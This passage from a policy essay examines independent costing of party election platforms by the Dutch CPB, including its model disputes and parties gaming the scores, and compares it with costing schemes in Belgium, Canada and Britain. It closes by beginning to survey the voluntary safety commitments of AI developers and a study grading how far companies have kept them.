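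The long-term figures look worse. The CPB expects the agreement to raise public debt in 2060 by 19 per cent of GDP, mainly because defence spending keeps growing until 2035 and the coalition plans to spend heavily on housing, climate and nitrogen in the 2030s. The VVD's platform would have reduced that debt by about as much. Bolhuis had already concluded that coalition negotiators look after the budget in the medium term and neglect the long term.

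The CPB's figures also differ from the coalition's own. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of answers to members of parliament, the bureau confirmed that it had not counted a planned saving from renewing the civil service. The three coalition parties hold 66 of the 150 seats, so they need opposition votes to carry out their plans.

### Slower final negotiations

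Bolhuis found no convincing evidence for the common argument that costing speeds up coalition formation because the parties no longer have to dispute whose figures are right. Formations have been about 5 per cent shorter since 1986, but fewer parties have been negotiating, which explains at least part of the difference.

The last phase of the talks, under the final mediator, has become about 95 per cent longer. Bolhuis thinks the costings encourage parties to negotiate in more detail. Parties also send draft agreements to the CPB, wait for the results, and reopen the talks if they dislike the results. This may produce better agreements, but it takes time. Dutch politics also changed in other ways after 1986, so costing may not explain the whole increase.

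### Why this does not prove discipline

The high correlations, including the one of 0.95, show continuity between platforms and coalition agreements, which could have several causes other than costing. Showing that costing makes parties keep their promises would require a comparison with coalitions whose partners had no costing, and Bolhuis's data contain almost none.

The most obvious explanation is that parties believe in their own platforms and have members who would object if they abandoned them. Dutch parties showed some continuity long before 1986. *Het democratisch mandaat van Nederlandse politieke partijen* (Louwerse, 2012) compared manifestos with parliamentary debates for six elections between 1950 and 2006, using software that estimates parties' positions from the words they use. The parties' positions relative to each other were much the same before and after the election in every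 case except 1972–1977. But the study measured what parties said in parliament, and restating a position there is easier than keeping a budget promise.

The economy could also produce a high correlation. Bolhuis found that before almost every election, parties broadly agreed on whether total spending should rise or fall, and that the direction depended on the state of the economy. In bad times, nearly all of them promise cuts, and whichever parties form a government make cuts. Senior civil servants also publish budget advice before each election, and the correlation between that advice and the budget balance in coalition agreements is 0.87. Negotiators who ignored their platforms and followed the official advice could still look fairly faithful to their promises.

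Nine elections is also a small sample. With nine cases, a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.99.

The closest comparison in his data is 2002, when the LPF joined the government without a costed manifesto. Leaving that year out widens the average gap between promised and agreed taxes on companies from 0.04 to 0.22 per cent of GDP, so the 2002 agreement differed from the others in this respect. But it is only one case, and the LPF was a new party.

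Bolhuis's method cannot measure how far three of the four partners in the 2024 agreement departed from their platforms, because those platforms had not been costed. The CPB did cost the agreement itself, at parliament's request, in its *Analyse hoofdlijnenakkoord 2025-2028* (2024). The method has the same problem with any party that refuses a costing.

### A study that could test it

A proper test would need a measure of promises that works equally well whether or not a party had its manifesto costed. Researchers could list the specific pledges in each manifesto, as Thomson did, and check which ones the government carried out. Economists could also estimate the cost of old manifestos, using the same method for every party.

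Researchers could then follow each party from the 1970s onwards and see what changed when it first took part in costing. The three largest parties joined in 1986, the SP in 2002, and NSC and BBB in 2025. If costing disciplines parties, they should make more affordable promises or keep more of their promises from the election at which they join. Parties that had not yet joined should show no such change at the same election.

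This would still leave a problem, because parties choose when to take part, and a party preparing to govern might make more modest promises anyway. The January 2003 election helps here because the CPB had no time to cost any platform, so no party had chosen to go without costing. If the parties' promises became noticeably more expensive than in 2002, when eight of them had taken part, and cheaper again in 2006, that would be fairly good evidence that costing restrains what parties promise. If they didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, since the parties had little time to rewrite manifestos that were only months old.

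### What voters learn

The CPB says it wants to help voters make an informed choice, but it is largely unknown whether it succeeds. Bolhuis notes that there has been little empirical research on the effects of the costings, and he found no evidence that taking part wins a party extra votes.

Voters may still learn something from the costings. Some may discover that a party's plans would increase poverty and vote for it anyway because they care more about immigration. Parties may also have removed their least popular measures before publication, in which case the costing would have influenced the election without any voter reacting to the figures.

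In principle, the costings should help people compare parties, which is hard to do from manifestos alone because parties mostly talk about the subjects that suit them. Thomson cites research on the United States and Britain in which about 85 per cent of one main party's pledges did not relate directly to any pledge by the other. The CPB reports the same indicators for every participating party, so the VVD's costing includes a poverty figure and GroenLinks-PvdA's includes an employment figure, whether or not the parties wanted to discuss those subjects.

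Voters learn less from the costings about the government they will get. The CPB analyses each platform as if the party could carry out all of it, although in practice every party needs coalition partners. In October 2025, someone who read the results for D66, the VVD and the CDA could have correctly predicted slower growth in health spending, because all three wanted it, but would have wrongly expected household taxes to be no higher than under existing policy. Anyone using the costings to predict a coalition's policies should probably assume that households will get less tax relief than the parties promise.

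News reports can add to the confusion. DutchNews' *New government’s plans will reduce spending power* (2026) reported in February that most people would have a little less to spend. This is correct relative to unchanged policy, but the CPB still projects that median purchasing power will rise under the agreement, by 0.2 per cent a year instead of 0.6 per cent.

A survey experiment could show how much voters take in from the costings. In the weeks between publication and the election, researchers could give a random half of their respondents a short news report on the costings and the other half a report on something else. A week later they would ask both groups which parties would cut health spending or raise taxes, and how they planned to vote. Ordinary news reports would be best, since very few voters will read 308 pages.

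## Disputes over the Dutch models and how parties adapt to them

Critics on the left say that the CPB's models favour cuts to welfare benefits, while critics on the right say that they leave out the gains from a better business climate. Economists complain that the costings omit gains that take a long time to appear and look more exact than they are. The 2025 costings addressed some of these objections. The CPB has had less success in stopping parties from choosing measures to suit the models.

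### Lower benefits, more employment

Cutting benefits generally raises structural employment in a party's costing. BIJ1 called the models ideological in a pamphlet. It also argued that they take the existing economic system as given and so leave power with banks and companies.

The employment result comes largely from Micsim, the CPB's model of how much people choose to work. Suppose a single person gets 1,300 euros a month in social assistance and could take home 1,500 by working three days a week (the amounts are invented). Working brings in an extra 200 euros, or 300 if the government cuts the benefit by 100. The CPB has estimated from past behaviour how people respond to such differences, and Micsim applies those estimates to each household's choice of working days and childcare days. If the share of people in this position who would work rises from 20 to 22 per cent, structural employment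 goes up, although the job is no better than before.

Micsim doesn't model whether an employer would hire these people. The CPB acknowledges that this matters most for low-paid work, where the minimum wage can stop firms from creating a job for everyone who wants one. It says it corrects for this when a party changes social assistance, or changes the minimum wage and assistance together, but mentions no correction for other measures, such as a cut in allowances.

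In 2011 Bos and Teulings defended the bureau's labour market estimates by saying that all parties broadly accepted them. Some parties have since refused a costing, which suggests that this is no longer true. Bos and Teulings also pointed out an opposite bias in the bureau's purchasing power figures, which hold jobs fixed. A benefit cut therefore appears as a pure loss for the unemployed, even if it makes some of them more likely to find work.

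The 1998 results also fit badly with the idea that the models favour the right. GroenLinks, the most left-wing of the five parties costed that year, had the best result on unemployment. *Evaluation of Dutch election programs* (Knoben, Kerkhofs and Graafland, 2004) reports that its plans lowered the unemployment rate by 2.0 percentage points in the CPB's model at the time, compared with 0.8 points for the VVD's. Unemployment in the model depended on the ratio of benefits to take-home pay, which a party could lower by raising take-home pay, as GroenLinks did with a tax credit for low-paid workers.

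Parties therefore score better in the models if they increase the reward for paid work, which either side can do. This is still a value judgement, because an hour spent caring for a parent adds nothing to structural employment. The 2025 edition dealt with this fairly well by reporting unpaid work and free time separately.

Eduard Bomhoff, an economist who was briefly an LPF minister in 2002, makes the opposite complaint in *De zwakke rekenmeesters van het CPB helpen GroenLinks-PvdA en benadelen JA21* (2025). He objects that the CPB gives every party the same underlying growth trend. In 2023 JA21 wanted small employers to pay a sick worker's wages for one year instead of two. By his account, the CPB recorded 300 million euros less in costs for employers and 300 million more in public benefits, so JA21 had to find that money elsewhere and got no credit for making firms less afraid to hire older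 applicants.

Bomhoff overstates his case, since the CPB does let the number of people willing to work differ between parties, and this affects growth. His objection about investment is stronger, though the October 2025 edition partly addressed it by describing the investment climate under each party. The CPB judged higher business taxes under GroenLinks-PvdA, NSC and the ChristenUnie unfavourable, and noted that JA21 would lower them.

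Putting a number on business confidence would be much harder. Bomhoff suggests that growth under GroenLinks-PvdA could be 0.3 per cent a year lower, which would cost the treasury 14 billion euros over a government's term, but he doesn't explain where the 0.3 comes from. The CPB later projected that growth would be 0.3 percentage points a year higher under that party's plans, because of the extra public spending. If the CPB had to guess how much investors would trust each party's leader, it would be far more open to accusations of bias than it is now.

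### Schools and nature

Better teaching for a six-year-old costs money now and brings in extra tax only when that child has a job. *Regeren met modellen* (2024), an issue of the Dutch economics journal ESB about the use of models in government, contains several complaints about how the CPB handles this delay. Bas Jacobs, an economist at VU Amsterdam, writes that hundreds of studies have found that an extra year of education raises a person's income by 5 to 10 per cent. Studies that separate the effect of schooling from ability find much the same. He accuses the bureau of wilfully ignoring these returns.

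Research spending has the same problem. Siegmann (2024), in *Doorrekening verkiezingsprogramma’s moet worden herzien*, notes that when a party spends more on research, its results include the cost but not the growth. Jasper Lukkezen, ESB's deputy editor, thinks the 2024 coalition might not have cut education and research if the CPB had counted their benefits. That is plausible but hard to prove, since the parties may have had other priorities.

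The CPB replied in 2023 that such effects are often indirect or appear only in the long run, so it cannot quantify them well. Bos and Teulings give a more specific reason: economists may know whether a measure brings a net benefit without knowing how far it can be taken before the gains stop. Most research suggests that smaller classes cost more than they are worth, so larger classes ought to bring a net benefit. Bos and Teulings ask how the CPB should then assess a party that proposes classes of 1,000 pupils. A party that proposed tripling the education budget would raise the same problem.

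In 2010 the CPB did estimate the long-run effect of parties' education proposals on GDP, after sorting the proposals by whether research showed them to be promising. It put the effect at 4 per cent for the VVD and a quarter of a per cent for the Socialist Party. An effect as large as the VVD's could outweigh most of the rest of a party's platform, so the bureau has good reason to be cautious about such estimates.

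The 2025 edition took a middle course by showing the effect on human capital, meaning how well educated people are, only as an arrow. The CPB reported that human capital would rise under GroenLinks-PvdA, D66, Volt and JA21 and fall under the VVD. A party can therefore no longer cut school budgets without visible harm in its results, but readers cannot compare that harm with the money saved.

The treatment of nature has changed in a similar way. In 2023 the CPB credited a party that scrapped climate subsidies with the full saving and described the risks in words, such as delays to building permits if nitrogen pollution stayed high. In 2025 every party got a rating for climate and nitrogen. The CPB found that greenhouse gas emissions would rise under the plans of NSC, BBB and JA21, which cut taxes and subsidies.

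Jaspers points out that the costing still ignores the economic effect of the full electricity grid, which will keep thousands of firms waiting for a connection until at least 2030. Schools and nature do now count, contrary to an old criticism, but probably for less than they should, because a saving of 5 billion euros makes a better headline than an effect shown as an arrow.

### A thousand runs of five platforms

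The CPB publishes most of its results as single figures. Bernard ter Haar, another contributor to ESB, complains that it rarely gives a range and that politicians treat the figures as certain. Knoben, Kerkhofs and Graafland tested how much one source of uncertainty matters. Graafland had earlier published on MIMIC, the model the CPB then used for long-term effects on the labour market.

Knoben and colleagues used the 1998 platforms because the CPB had stopped publishing the necessary detail after that year. They ran the platforms through Mini-MIMIC, a small version of MIMIC that the CPB had built to make the model's workings easier to follow. Mini-MIMIC has 17 parameters, the fixed numbers that determine how people and firms respond to a change. Eight are statistical estimates with a known margin of error. One of these measures how easily firms can replace low-skilled workers with high-skilled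 ones.

The researchers drew new values for all eight at random, with values near the original estimate more likely than distant ones. They recalculated the effects of each platform and repeated this 1,000 times, keeping the baseline the same. This technique, called Monte Carlo analysis, shows how far the results spread when the inputs are uncertain. The ranges in the table contain 90 per cent of the results.

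| | Fall in unemployment, % points: average (range) | Same result in the full MIMIC model | Rise in employment, %: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PvdA | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) | 1.0 | 1.1 (0.8–1.3) |
| CDA | 0.6 (0.4–0.7) | 0.1 | 1.5 (1.2–1.7) |
| VVD | 0.7 (0.6–0.8) | 0.8 | 1.7 (1.4–2.0) |
| D66 | 1.2 (1.0–1.4) | 0.6 | 1.4 (1.2–1.6) |
| GroenLinks | 1.9 (1.6–2.0) | 2.0 | 2.7 (2.5–2.9) |

Knoben and colleagues call the ranges surprisingly small. The parties' ranking on unemployment stayed the same in almost every run, because a new set of parameters tends to move all the parties in the same direction. The ranking on employment changed in 68 per cent of the runs, mostly because the CDA and D66, which had both started at 1.3 per cent, swapped places. GroenLinks came first, the VVD second and the PvdA last in 94 per cent of the runs.

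The study left out most of the other reasons a costing could be wrong. Economists might have chosen the wrong theory or equations, or combined the results of several models badly. Some measures have effects that no model captures. The baseline forecast may also be far off, although that matters less for comparing parties.

The table shows how much the choice of model matters. Mini-MIMIC and MIMIC rest on the same research, yet for three of the five parties the full model's unemployment figure falls outside the small model's range. For D66 the difference was 36,000 people. Knoben and colleagues add that the gaps widen when independent institutes build their own models. Their study therefore supports the CPB's advice to compare parties and ignore small differences, but it doesn't show that the figures are accurate. The CPB has replaced these models since 1998.

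Siegmann proposes keeping exact figures for spending, taxes and direct effects, but describing effects on jobs and purchasing power in words. Ranges would be better, because describing effects in words can obscure large differences as well as small ones. The CPB already runs many simulations of public debt in 2060, so it could presumably do the same for some of its other results.

### Omtzigt and the purchasing power figures

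Pieter Omtzigt, then a CDA member of parliament and later the founder of NSC, made the best-known case against the bureau's influence in a February 2021 lecture titled "Models rule The Hague". In the passage that ESB quotes, he argued that politicians had focused on models instead of reality. The result, he said, was a tax system so complicated that policymakers did not understand it themselves, and they did not mind as long as the purchasing power figures looked good on paper.

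Other economists support part of this. Ter Haar writes that politicians fine-tune taxes every year to get the right purchasing power figures, to the horror of the CPB itself. Lukkezen cites research that pay rises and changes in people's own lives affect their purchasing power ten times as much as policy does. Politicians therefore spend much effort on small average effects that many people won't recognise in their own finances.

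The 2025 costings gave Omtzigt's argument some further support. The CPB described the existing tax and benefit system as highly complex, with many people having to repay money and others not claiming what they are due. Volt, JA21 and the ChristenUnie each proposed to replace most of it with something simpler. The CPB projected that these plans would reduce hours worked and create large differences between winners and losers. It mentioned the gain in simplicity in the text but had no indicator for it, so a party that took Omtzigt's advice would see the drawbacks of simplification in its scores but not the benefit.

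The usual reply is that someone has to do the calculations. In 2023, DutchNews.nl reported the Volkskrant newspaper's argument that an independent check helps voters see what a promised tax cut could mean for health care or schools. Omtzigt's own conduct supports this reply. ESB recounts that in 2024, when NSC was in government, he negotiated late into the night with his coalition partners over the same kind of purchasing power figures. Lukkezen concludes that anyone who wants to govern the country apparently cannot avoid such figures.

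The reply is a good argument for independent costing, but it doesn't show that a single bureau should do all of it. In 2023 Wim Suyker, a former CPB economist, worked out the budget effects of the platforms of parties that had refused a costing. Siegmann thinks he had some success. Competing with the bureau on growth or employment would be harder, because those estimates require large models. The CPB could also do more to limit its own influence. In *Politici gebruik die CPB doorrekening als basis niet als bijbel* ("Politicians, use the CPB costing as a basis, not as a bible"), Boot and Van Praag (2021) urged the bureau to explain its limitations and offer more qualitative judgement, and warned it not to encourage "reverse engineering".

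### Writing a platform for the score

Reverse engineering here means starting from the result a party wants and working back to the measures that produce it. Bos and Teulings, writing from inside the bureau, acknowledge that parties look for measures whose benefits show up in the costing but whose drawbacks do not.

Their example is the taxation of pensions. Dutch workers pay tax on their pensions but not on the money they put into them. Suppose the government taxed the contributions instead. From a worker who saves 1,000 euros and pays 40 per cent tax, it would gain 400 euros now but lose the tax it would have collected decades later. A costing that stops after four years includes the gain but not the loss.

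The CPB largely closed this loophole in 2002 by starting to estimate long-term effects on the budget, but reopened it in 2023 by leaving those estimates out. Several parties proposed to limit the tax relief on pension saving, and the CPB counted the extra revenue while warning that revenue would fall later. The parties may have been gaming the costing, or they may have thought that high earners get too much tax relief.

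Siegmann calls such measures "free beer", citing higher taxes on foreign companies as an example. These taxes bring in revenue, but the results omit the damage to the country's competitive position because nobody can quantify it. Bomhoff (2023), in *De rekenmodellen van het Centraal Planbureau houden vooral rekening met links*, suggests that GroenLinks tended to win the CPB's test because its former member of parliament Kees Vendrik had long ago seen through it. The suggestion may be unfair, since a tax credit designed to do well in the model could also help people find work.

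A worse problem is that some parties may submit measures they don't intend to carry out. Ter Haar writes in ESB that experienced party representatives add a few such measures because they improve the budget figures. He names no party or measure, and his claim is hard to check because the parties' talks with the bureau are confidential.

This is easier because the list is separate from the manifesto. According to Siegmann, most parties had no financial section in their 2023 manifestos, so the specialists who dealt with the CPB filled in the figures later. They could invent new measures that didn't contradict the manifesto. Siegmann calls the result an "alternative reality". The separate list has some benefits, but it means that party members vote on a text with few figures, and a handful of people then settle the figures in private.

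The bureau publishes every list, so in principle anyone can look for suspicious items. Jaspers tried to read the 2025 edition and called it a maze that no normal person could get through. He estimated that the ten parties had proposed about 1,500 measures in total. D66 alone proposed social security changes worth almost 33 billion euros, but their net effect was 0.2 billion because they largely offset each other. Voters can use the summary tables to compare parties without reading every measure, but the tables don't help anyone find the few measures that a party may have added to improve its score.

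Jaspers also claims that the CPB cannot cost radical plans, so they earn no points. This is an overstatement, since the CPB costed three overhauls of the tax system that year.

### How unworkable measures get through

It is hard to find a measure that improved a party's results and then clearly failed in government, because most platforms never become policy and coalition partners usually rewrite the parts that do. The CPB acknowledges, however, that large efficiency cuts to government have often failed.

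Efficiency cuts used to be attractive to parties because the costing showed the saving but could not show poorer services. In 2006 the PvdA's manifesto counted on saving 3.6 billion euros on the civil service. DutchNews' *Manifesto finances under CPB fire* reported that sources at the CPB considered 2.7 billion more realistic and would halve the 4 billion the CDA planned to save through efficiency in health care. The CPB was already sceptical, but still open to a large saving. By 2023 it had concluded that big efficiency cuts had often proved too ambitious, and it accepted no more than 0.4 billion from general efficiency cuts to central government. The PvdA's figure is only roughly comparable with this limit, because the party may also have planned to scrap particular tasks, which the limit doesn't cover.

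In 2023 the CPB thought it very doubtful that the government could introduce a kilometre charge, a tax on each kilometre driven, by 2028. It still included the charge to show the effect on the budget, in line with its lenient rule on timing. It also ignored the extra risk of asking the same agencies to carry out several reforms at once. A party's 2028 figures could therefore include a tax that might not be in force by then.

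The bureau was stricter about GroenLinks-PvdA's spending that year, assuming that 1.1 billion euros would go unspent because the party could not create so many jobs in four years. It seems inconsistent to reduce a party's figures for a shortage of workers but not for a shortage of time to build a tax system.

The kilometre charge may still prove workable. In 2025 five parties proposed a charge per kilometre or for driving in congested areas, and the CPB added the cost of setting up and running the charge to their transport spending.

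Siegmann proposes that the CPB cost each party's published manifesto without involving the party. A party could avoid this by including a clear financial section in its manifesto. Costing the published text would stop parties from adding measures that their manifestos don't mention. But where a manifesto was vague, the CPB would have to leave the promise out or choose the details itself.

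## Compulsory, on-request and rejected costing in Belgium, Canada and Britain

Dutch parties can refuse a costing because no law requires one. Since 2014, a Belgian law has required one from parties with seats in parliament. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer has costed campaign promises on request since 2019, and Britain has debated independent costing since 2010 without adopting it. These cases give some idea of how much of the Dutch practice other countries can copy, and of whether a law can replace the pressure Dutch parties put on each other.

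### Belgium: compulsory, but the party picks the measures

Servais Verherstraeten, a Flemish Christian Democrat, and several colleagues introduced the Belgian bill in the 2010–11 session of parliament. They first wanted the Court of Audit, which checks the government's accounts, to examine manifestos. In March 2014 a committee of the Chamber of Representatives heard from the court, the central bank, an advisory council on public finance and the Federal Planning Bureau, which makes Belgium's official economic forecasts. The final bill gave the job to the Planning Bureau.

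The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi relatif au chiffrage par le Bureau fédéral du Plan* (2014) requires every party with a seat in the Chamber or in a regional or community parliament to have its "list of priorities" costed. The list contains the proposals the party would carry out first, up to a maximum number. The Planning Bureau estimates their effects on public finances, social security, the environment and mobility, and on the purchasing power and employment of different income groups.

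The procedure resembles the Dutch one. A party sends its list at least 100 days before the election and receives a draft costing at least 60 days before. It can discuss the draft with the Planning Bureau in confidence, change its proposals, and comment until 30 days before the election. The Planning Bureau publishes the results at least 15 days before. Unlike the Dutch rules, the law does not let a party withdraw if it dislikes the draft, but it sets no penalty for a party that submits nothing. The law took effect on 26 May 2014, the day after that year's federal election, so no party had to comply for another five years.

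Before anyone had used the law, the four governing parties moved to narrow it. De Coninck, Clarinval and colleagues (2018), in *Proposition de loi modifiant la loi du 22 mai 2014*, proposed a maximum of three to five priorities per party. They also wanted to exempt parties that had seats only in regional or community parliaments, stop costing parties with no seats, and make every deadline fifteen days earlier, citing the Dutch timetable. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Projet de loi modifiant la loi du 22 mai 2014* records 87 votes in favour of the bill and 52 abstentions.

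A limit of five priorities allows more than five measures, because De Coninck and colleagues defined a priority as a group of measures that belong together. In 2019 the Flemish socialist party, then called sp.a, submitted five priorities: pensions, care and welfare, pay, housing, and financing. In a background note, the party said it had chosen a broad, budget-neutral package over a handful of measures (sp.a, 2019). The party was praising itself, but the remark suggests that a handful would have met the legal duty.

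This makes the results hard to compare. Suppose a party plans to spend 4 billion euros on pensions, cut taxes by 3 billion and save 5 billion on the civil service. The whole platform would worsen the budget balance by 2 billion. If the party lists only the tax cut and the saving, the costing shows an improvement of 2 billion, even though every figure is correct. A rival that lists everything looks less careful with money than if it had been equally selective.

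In 2024 the Planning Bureau costed a selection of each party's measures, according to Belga News Agency's *Who do I vote for if I want a smaller budget deficit?* (2024). The Brussels Times' *Balancing the budget and a millionaire's tax* reports that no party's proposals would have brought the deficit below the European Union's limit of 3 per cent of GDP. Average growth ranged from 1.3 per cent a year under the far-left PTB-PVDA's proposals to 1.7 per cent under those of the liberal MR. These figures cover only what the parties chose to submit, so a party might have had further savings or expensive promises that the Planning Bureau never saw.

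Still, the law brought in the kinds of parties that no longer take part voluntarily in the Netherlands. The 2024 results included the PTB-PVDA and the far-right Vlaams Belang, whose tax cuts would have increased the deficit. Their nearest Dutch counterparts, the SP and the PVV, refused a costing in 2023 and 2025. Belgium also achieved this participation at its first attempt, while Dutch participation took more than two decades to peak. A law can evidently bring in parties with little reason to volunteer, though it can't make them submit the measures that voters would most like to know about.

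### Canada: the party decides what to publish

Canada's parliament created its costing service in 2017 by amending the Parliament of Canada Act. The Canadian Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Legislative Mandate* explains that, under section 79.21, the office estimates the cost of any campaign proposal that a party or independent member is considering. It does this in the 120 days before a fixed-date election, or once Parliament dissolves for an election.

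The Canadian Parliamentary Budget Officer's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* states that a party with at least 12 members in the House of Commons applies through an authorised representative, while members of smaller parties can apply for themselves. A party with no seats can't use the service. The office doesn't reveal an estimate, or even that anyone asked for it, unless the requester agrees in writing to publish it.

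For the 2019 election, the first with the service, the office costed over 200 requests and published over 100 of the estimates. The parties therefore kept roughly half to themselves. Some of these were probably for ideas that a party dropped after seeing the cost, and others may have been for promises that it made anyway. Nobody outside the office and the parties can tell how many there were of each.

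At one point in the 2019 campaign, the Conservatives and the left-wing New Democrats were the only main parties to have released costings, Unrau reported in a right-wing outlet (*Trudeau non-committal while Conservatives, NDP only parties to release independent platform cost*). The governing Liberals had put the first-year cost of a set of promises to new parents at C$800 million, without an estimate from the office.

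The 2025 election was the third with the costing service. According to *Report on the Activities of the Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer* (Perreault, 2025), Parliament was dissolved on 23 March for an election on 28 April, ahead of the fixed date. That left the service 36 days instead of 120. The office released its baseline the day after dissolution, along with online tools that parties could use to build their platforms.

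A party that publishes a costing rather than keeping it private still risks giving its opponents an official figure to use against it. In October 2025, half a year after the election, the Liberal member Turnbull (2025) cited the office's costing of a Conservative platform promise, which he put at about C$44 billion over five years.

The Canadian rules also weaken the argument that voters will assume the worst about a party that stays silent. That argument works best when each party has a single figure to publish or withhold, but a Canadian party may have dozens. Suppose it has ten promises costed, and six come out close to its own estimates while four come out twice as high. It can publish the six and advertise that an independent office has checked its figures. Sceptical voters could assume the worst about the other four, but only if they noticed which ones were missing. A missing estimate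 could also have an innocent explanation, since the party might not have requested it or the office might not have finished it in time.

To prevent the most obvious abuses, the office may speak up if a party passes off its own estimate as the office's or presents a costing as an endorsement. It does not judge the platform as a whole. A university institute in Ottawa comes closer to that by grading how well each party's proposals, fiscal plan and assumptions fit together. According to Policy Magazine's *Following the Money in the 2025 Party Platforms*, every party scored a pass or better in 2025.

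### Britain: Labour asks for an audit

Britain already had a suitable body when Labour proposed manifesto audits. The Conservative chancellor George Osborne had created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010. It produces the government's official forecasts and checks the costings of its tax and welfare measures. According to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026), only the Belgian Planning Bureau and the CPB share the OBR's role as official forecaster. But the law kept the OBR out of party politics, and it could not examine alternatives to government policy.

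On 22 September 2013 Ed Balls, Labour's shadow chancellor, wrote to Robert Chote, the OBR's chairman, asking for the OBR to examine Labour's manifesto for the 2015 election. His plan was voluntary and covered any party with at least 5 per cent of the seats in the House of Commons, which then meant the Conservatives, Labour and the Liberal Democrats. A party would get its figures from a body such as the House of Commons Library or the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a private research institute, and the OBR would scrutinise and certify them.

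Government lawyers advised that this needed a new law, so Labour could not proceed without the government's support. In October Balls sent Osborne two draft clauses and, by his own account, never got a reply. Eaton (2013) argued in the New Statesman that the Conservatives were never likely to agree, because they planned to campaign on a "black hole" in Labour's plans and an audit might show that there wasn't one.

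### What Chote told parliament

Chote supported the idea in principle. In the Treasury Committee's *The costing of pre-election policy proposals* (2014), the record of a hearing on 12 March 2014, he argued that it could improve public debate and the parties' policies, and make coalition talks easier. He said that doing it by 2015 would be "difficult but by no means impossible". The parties would have to agree by early summer on the principle and on the rules: who could take part, which policies the OBR would examine, the timetable, and the role of civil servants. Asked whether agreement was likely, he answered, "Not at the moment, no."

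Chote rejected the cheapest part of Labour's plan, Balls's proposal that the OBR certify figures parties had obtained elsewhere. He did not want to look over a consultant's report and sign it off, because he could imagine telling an opposition party that a policy would cost £300 million, only for a proper costing to put it at £1.5 billion once the party had won. He thought the people who would cost the policy in government should also cost it before the election.

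Most of those people did not work for the OBR. Chote pointed out that the Dutch bureau had 150 staff and the American budget office 250, whereas the OBR relied on analysts in the tax authority and the ministries. The government would have to change conventions, dating from 1964, that restricted contact between civil servants and the opposition. The OBR also had no experience of checking departmental spending plans. If a party promised to cancel a railway and hire nurses with the money, the OBR would need to find out how much the railway cost and how many nurses the money would pay for.

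The parties would also have to settle their manifestos much earlier than usual. Chote wanted preliminary talks in the autumn and draft costings before the spring budget. The OBR would then update the costings using the new forecast. It would also need a limit on how often a party could revise a policy after seeing its cost, or it might become a consultant to the parties.

Another question was what counts as a promise. Chote described the Dutch approach, under which the examiner looks only at what parties submit, as the cleanest and simplest. Examining other commitments as well could mean ruling on every stray remark at a campaign meeting.

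MPs pressed him on whether a bruising election could damage an institution as young as the OBR. He replied that others would have to judge its credibility, and that he worried more about whether the parties could agree in time. He added that the first attempt would be difficult whenever the OBR made it.

### The government says no, several times

Labour forced a debate on 25 June 2014. According to Hansard's *Office for Budget Responsibility (Manifesto Audits)* (2014), the Treasury minister Nicky Morgan argued that the OBR was too new to be drawn into party politics at its first general election. She quoted a letter from Chote warning that a rushed or underfunded attempt could be "very damaging to the OBR". Her colleague David Gauke said the plan would fundamentally change how civil servants dealt with the opposition.

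Balls replied that Chote had told him the previous Friday that the work could still go ahead if the parties agreed by the end of June. Nobody else in the debate could confirm this conversation, but it matched the evidence Chote gave in March. Jacob Rees-Mogg, a Conservative, suggested that Balls lacked control over his colleagues' spending promises, and Balls came close to admitting that this was one reason he wanted an audit. MPs rejected Labour's wording by 289 votes to 218 and then backed the government's amendment, which stated that it would be better to consider the matter at the start of the next parliament.

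Manifesto costing was rejected again in the next parliament, when a Treasury official, David Ramsden, reviewed the OBR and concluded that it was a bad idea. The Treasury Committee's Conservative chair, Andrew Tyrie, who had wanted manifesto costing for 20 years, was scathing. In WiredGov's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report*, he pointed out that Ramsden reported to the chancellor, who opposed the idea, and had not asked the political parties for their views. The objection about timing no longer applied by then, so it was probably never the main one.

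Without an agreed body to cost manifestos, governments have been tempted to cost their opponents' policies themselves. Gemma Tetlow of the Institute for Government, a think tank, says that just before the 2019 campaign the chancellor wanted to publish Treasury estimates of the cost of Labour's policies, based on assumptions that ministers had chosen. The head of the civil service refused to allow it.

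Labour returned to power in 2024 and soon changed the law on the OBR, but not in the way Balls had proposed. Full Fact's *Have changes to the role of the OBR been set out* describes the new act, under which the Treasury must ask the OBR for a report before ministers announce very large tax or spending measures. Opposition parties still have no right to a costing. The IFS fills part of the gap. In 2024 it judged that the spending cuts in Reform UK's manifesto would save less, and its tax cuts would cost more, than the party claimed.

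By 2026 politicians were debating whether to keep the OBR. According to the BBC's *Reform plans to keep UK's budget watchdog* (2026), Reform UK's leader, Nigel Farage, questioned the need for it in January, but his party decided in February to keep and reform it. In September the Treasury Committee's *Don’t shoot the messenger* (2026) defended the OBR's independence and recommended an additional ten-year forecast. The changes it announced did not include manifesto costing.

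### Why rivals agree to some schemes and not others

In 2014 British MPs on both sides praised Chote and valued the OBR's independence, but they disagreed about whether it should cost the opposition's policies. The change needed a law, so the government could settle the question alone. The CPB needed no such law in 1986 and could accept a request from the three largest parties.

Agreement on who examines the manifestos is still necessary, though not sufficient. A law that forces a party to submit its manifesto can't make supporters who distrust the examiner believe the result.

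Parties seem more willing to accept scrutiny when they keep some control over the result. Belgian and Canadian parties, like Dutch ones, can keep awkward promises out of the published figures, and Australia's compulsory report is published only after the election. Designers of such a scheme therefore face a trade-off, because the features that would make it most informative also give parties the most reason to block it.

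## What outside scrutiny AI developers accept today

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have signed five major sets of safety promises since 2023. Some also let outsiders test their models before release, and research groups grade the developers, mostly using what the developers publish. Nearly all of this was voluntary at first, but the European Union and California have since made part of it compulsory, and New York will follow in January 2027.

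### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. A year later, nine more had joined. The companies promised, among other things, to have both their own staff and outsiders test models before release, to protect the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which would let a thief run the model), and to publish what their models can and can't do.

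*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 52 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the first six places, each scoring at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

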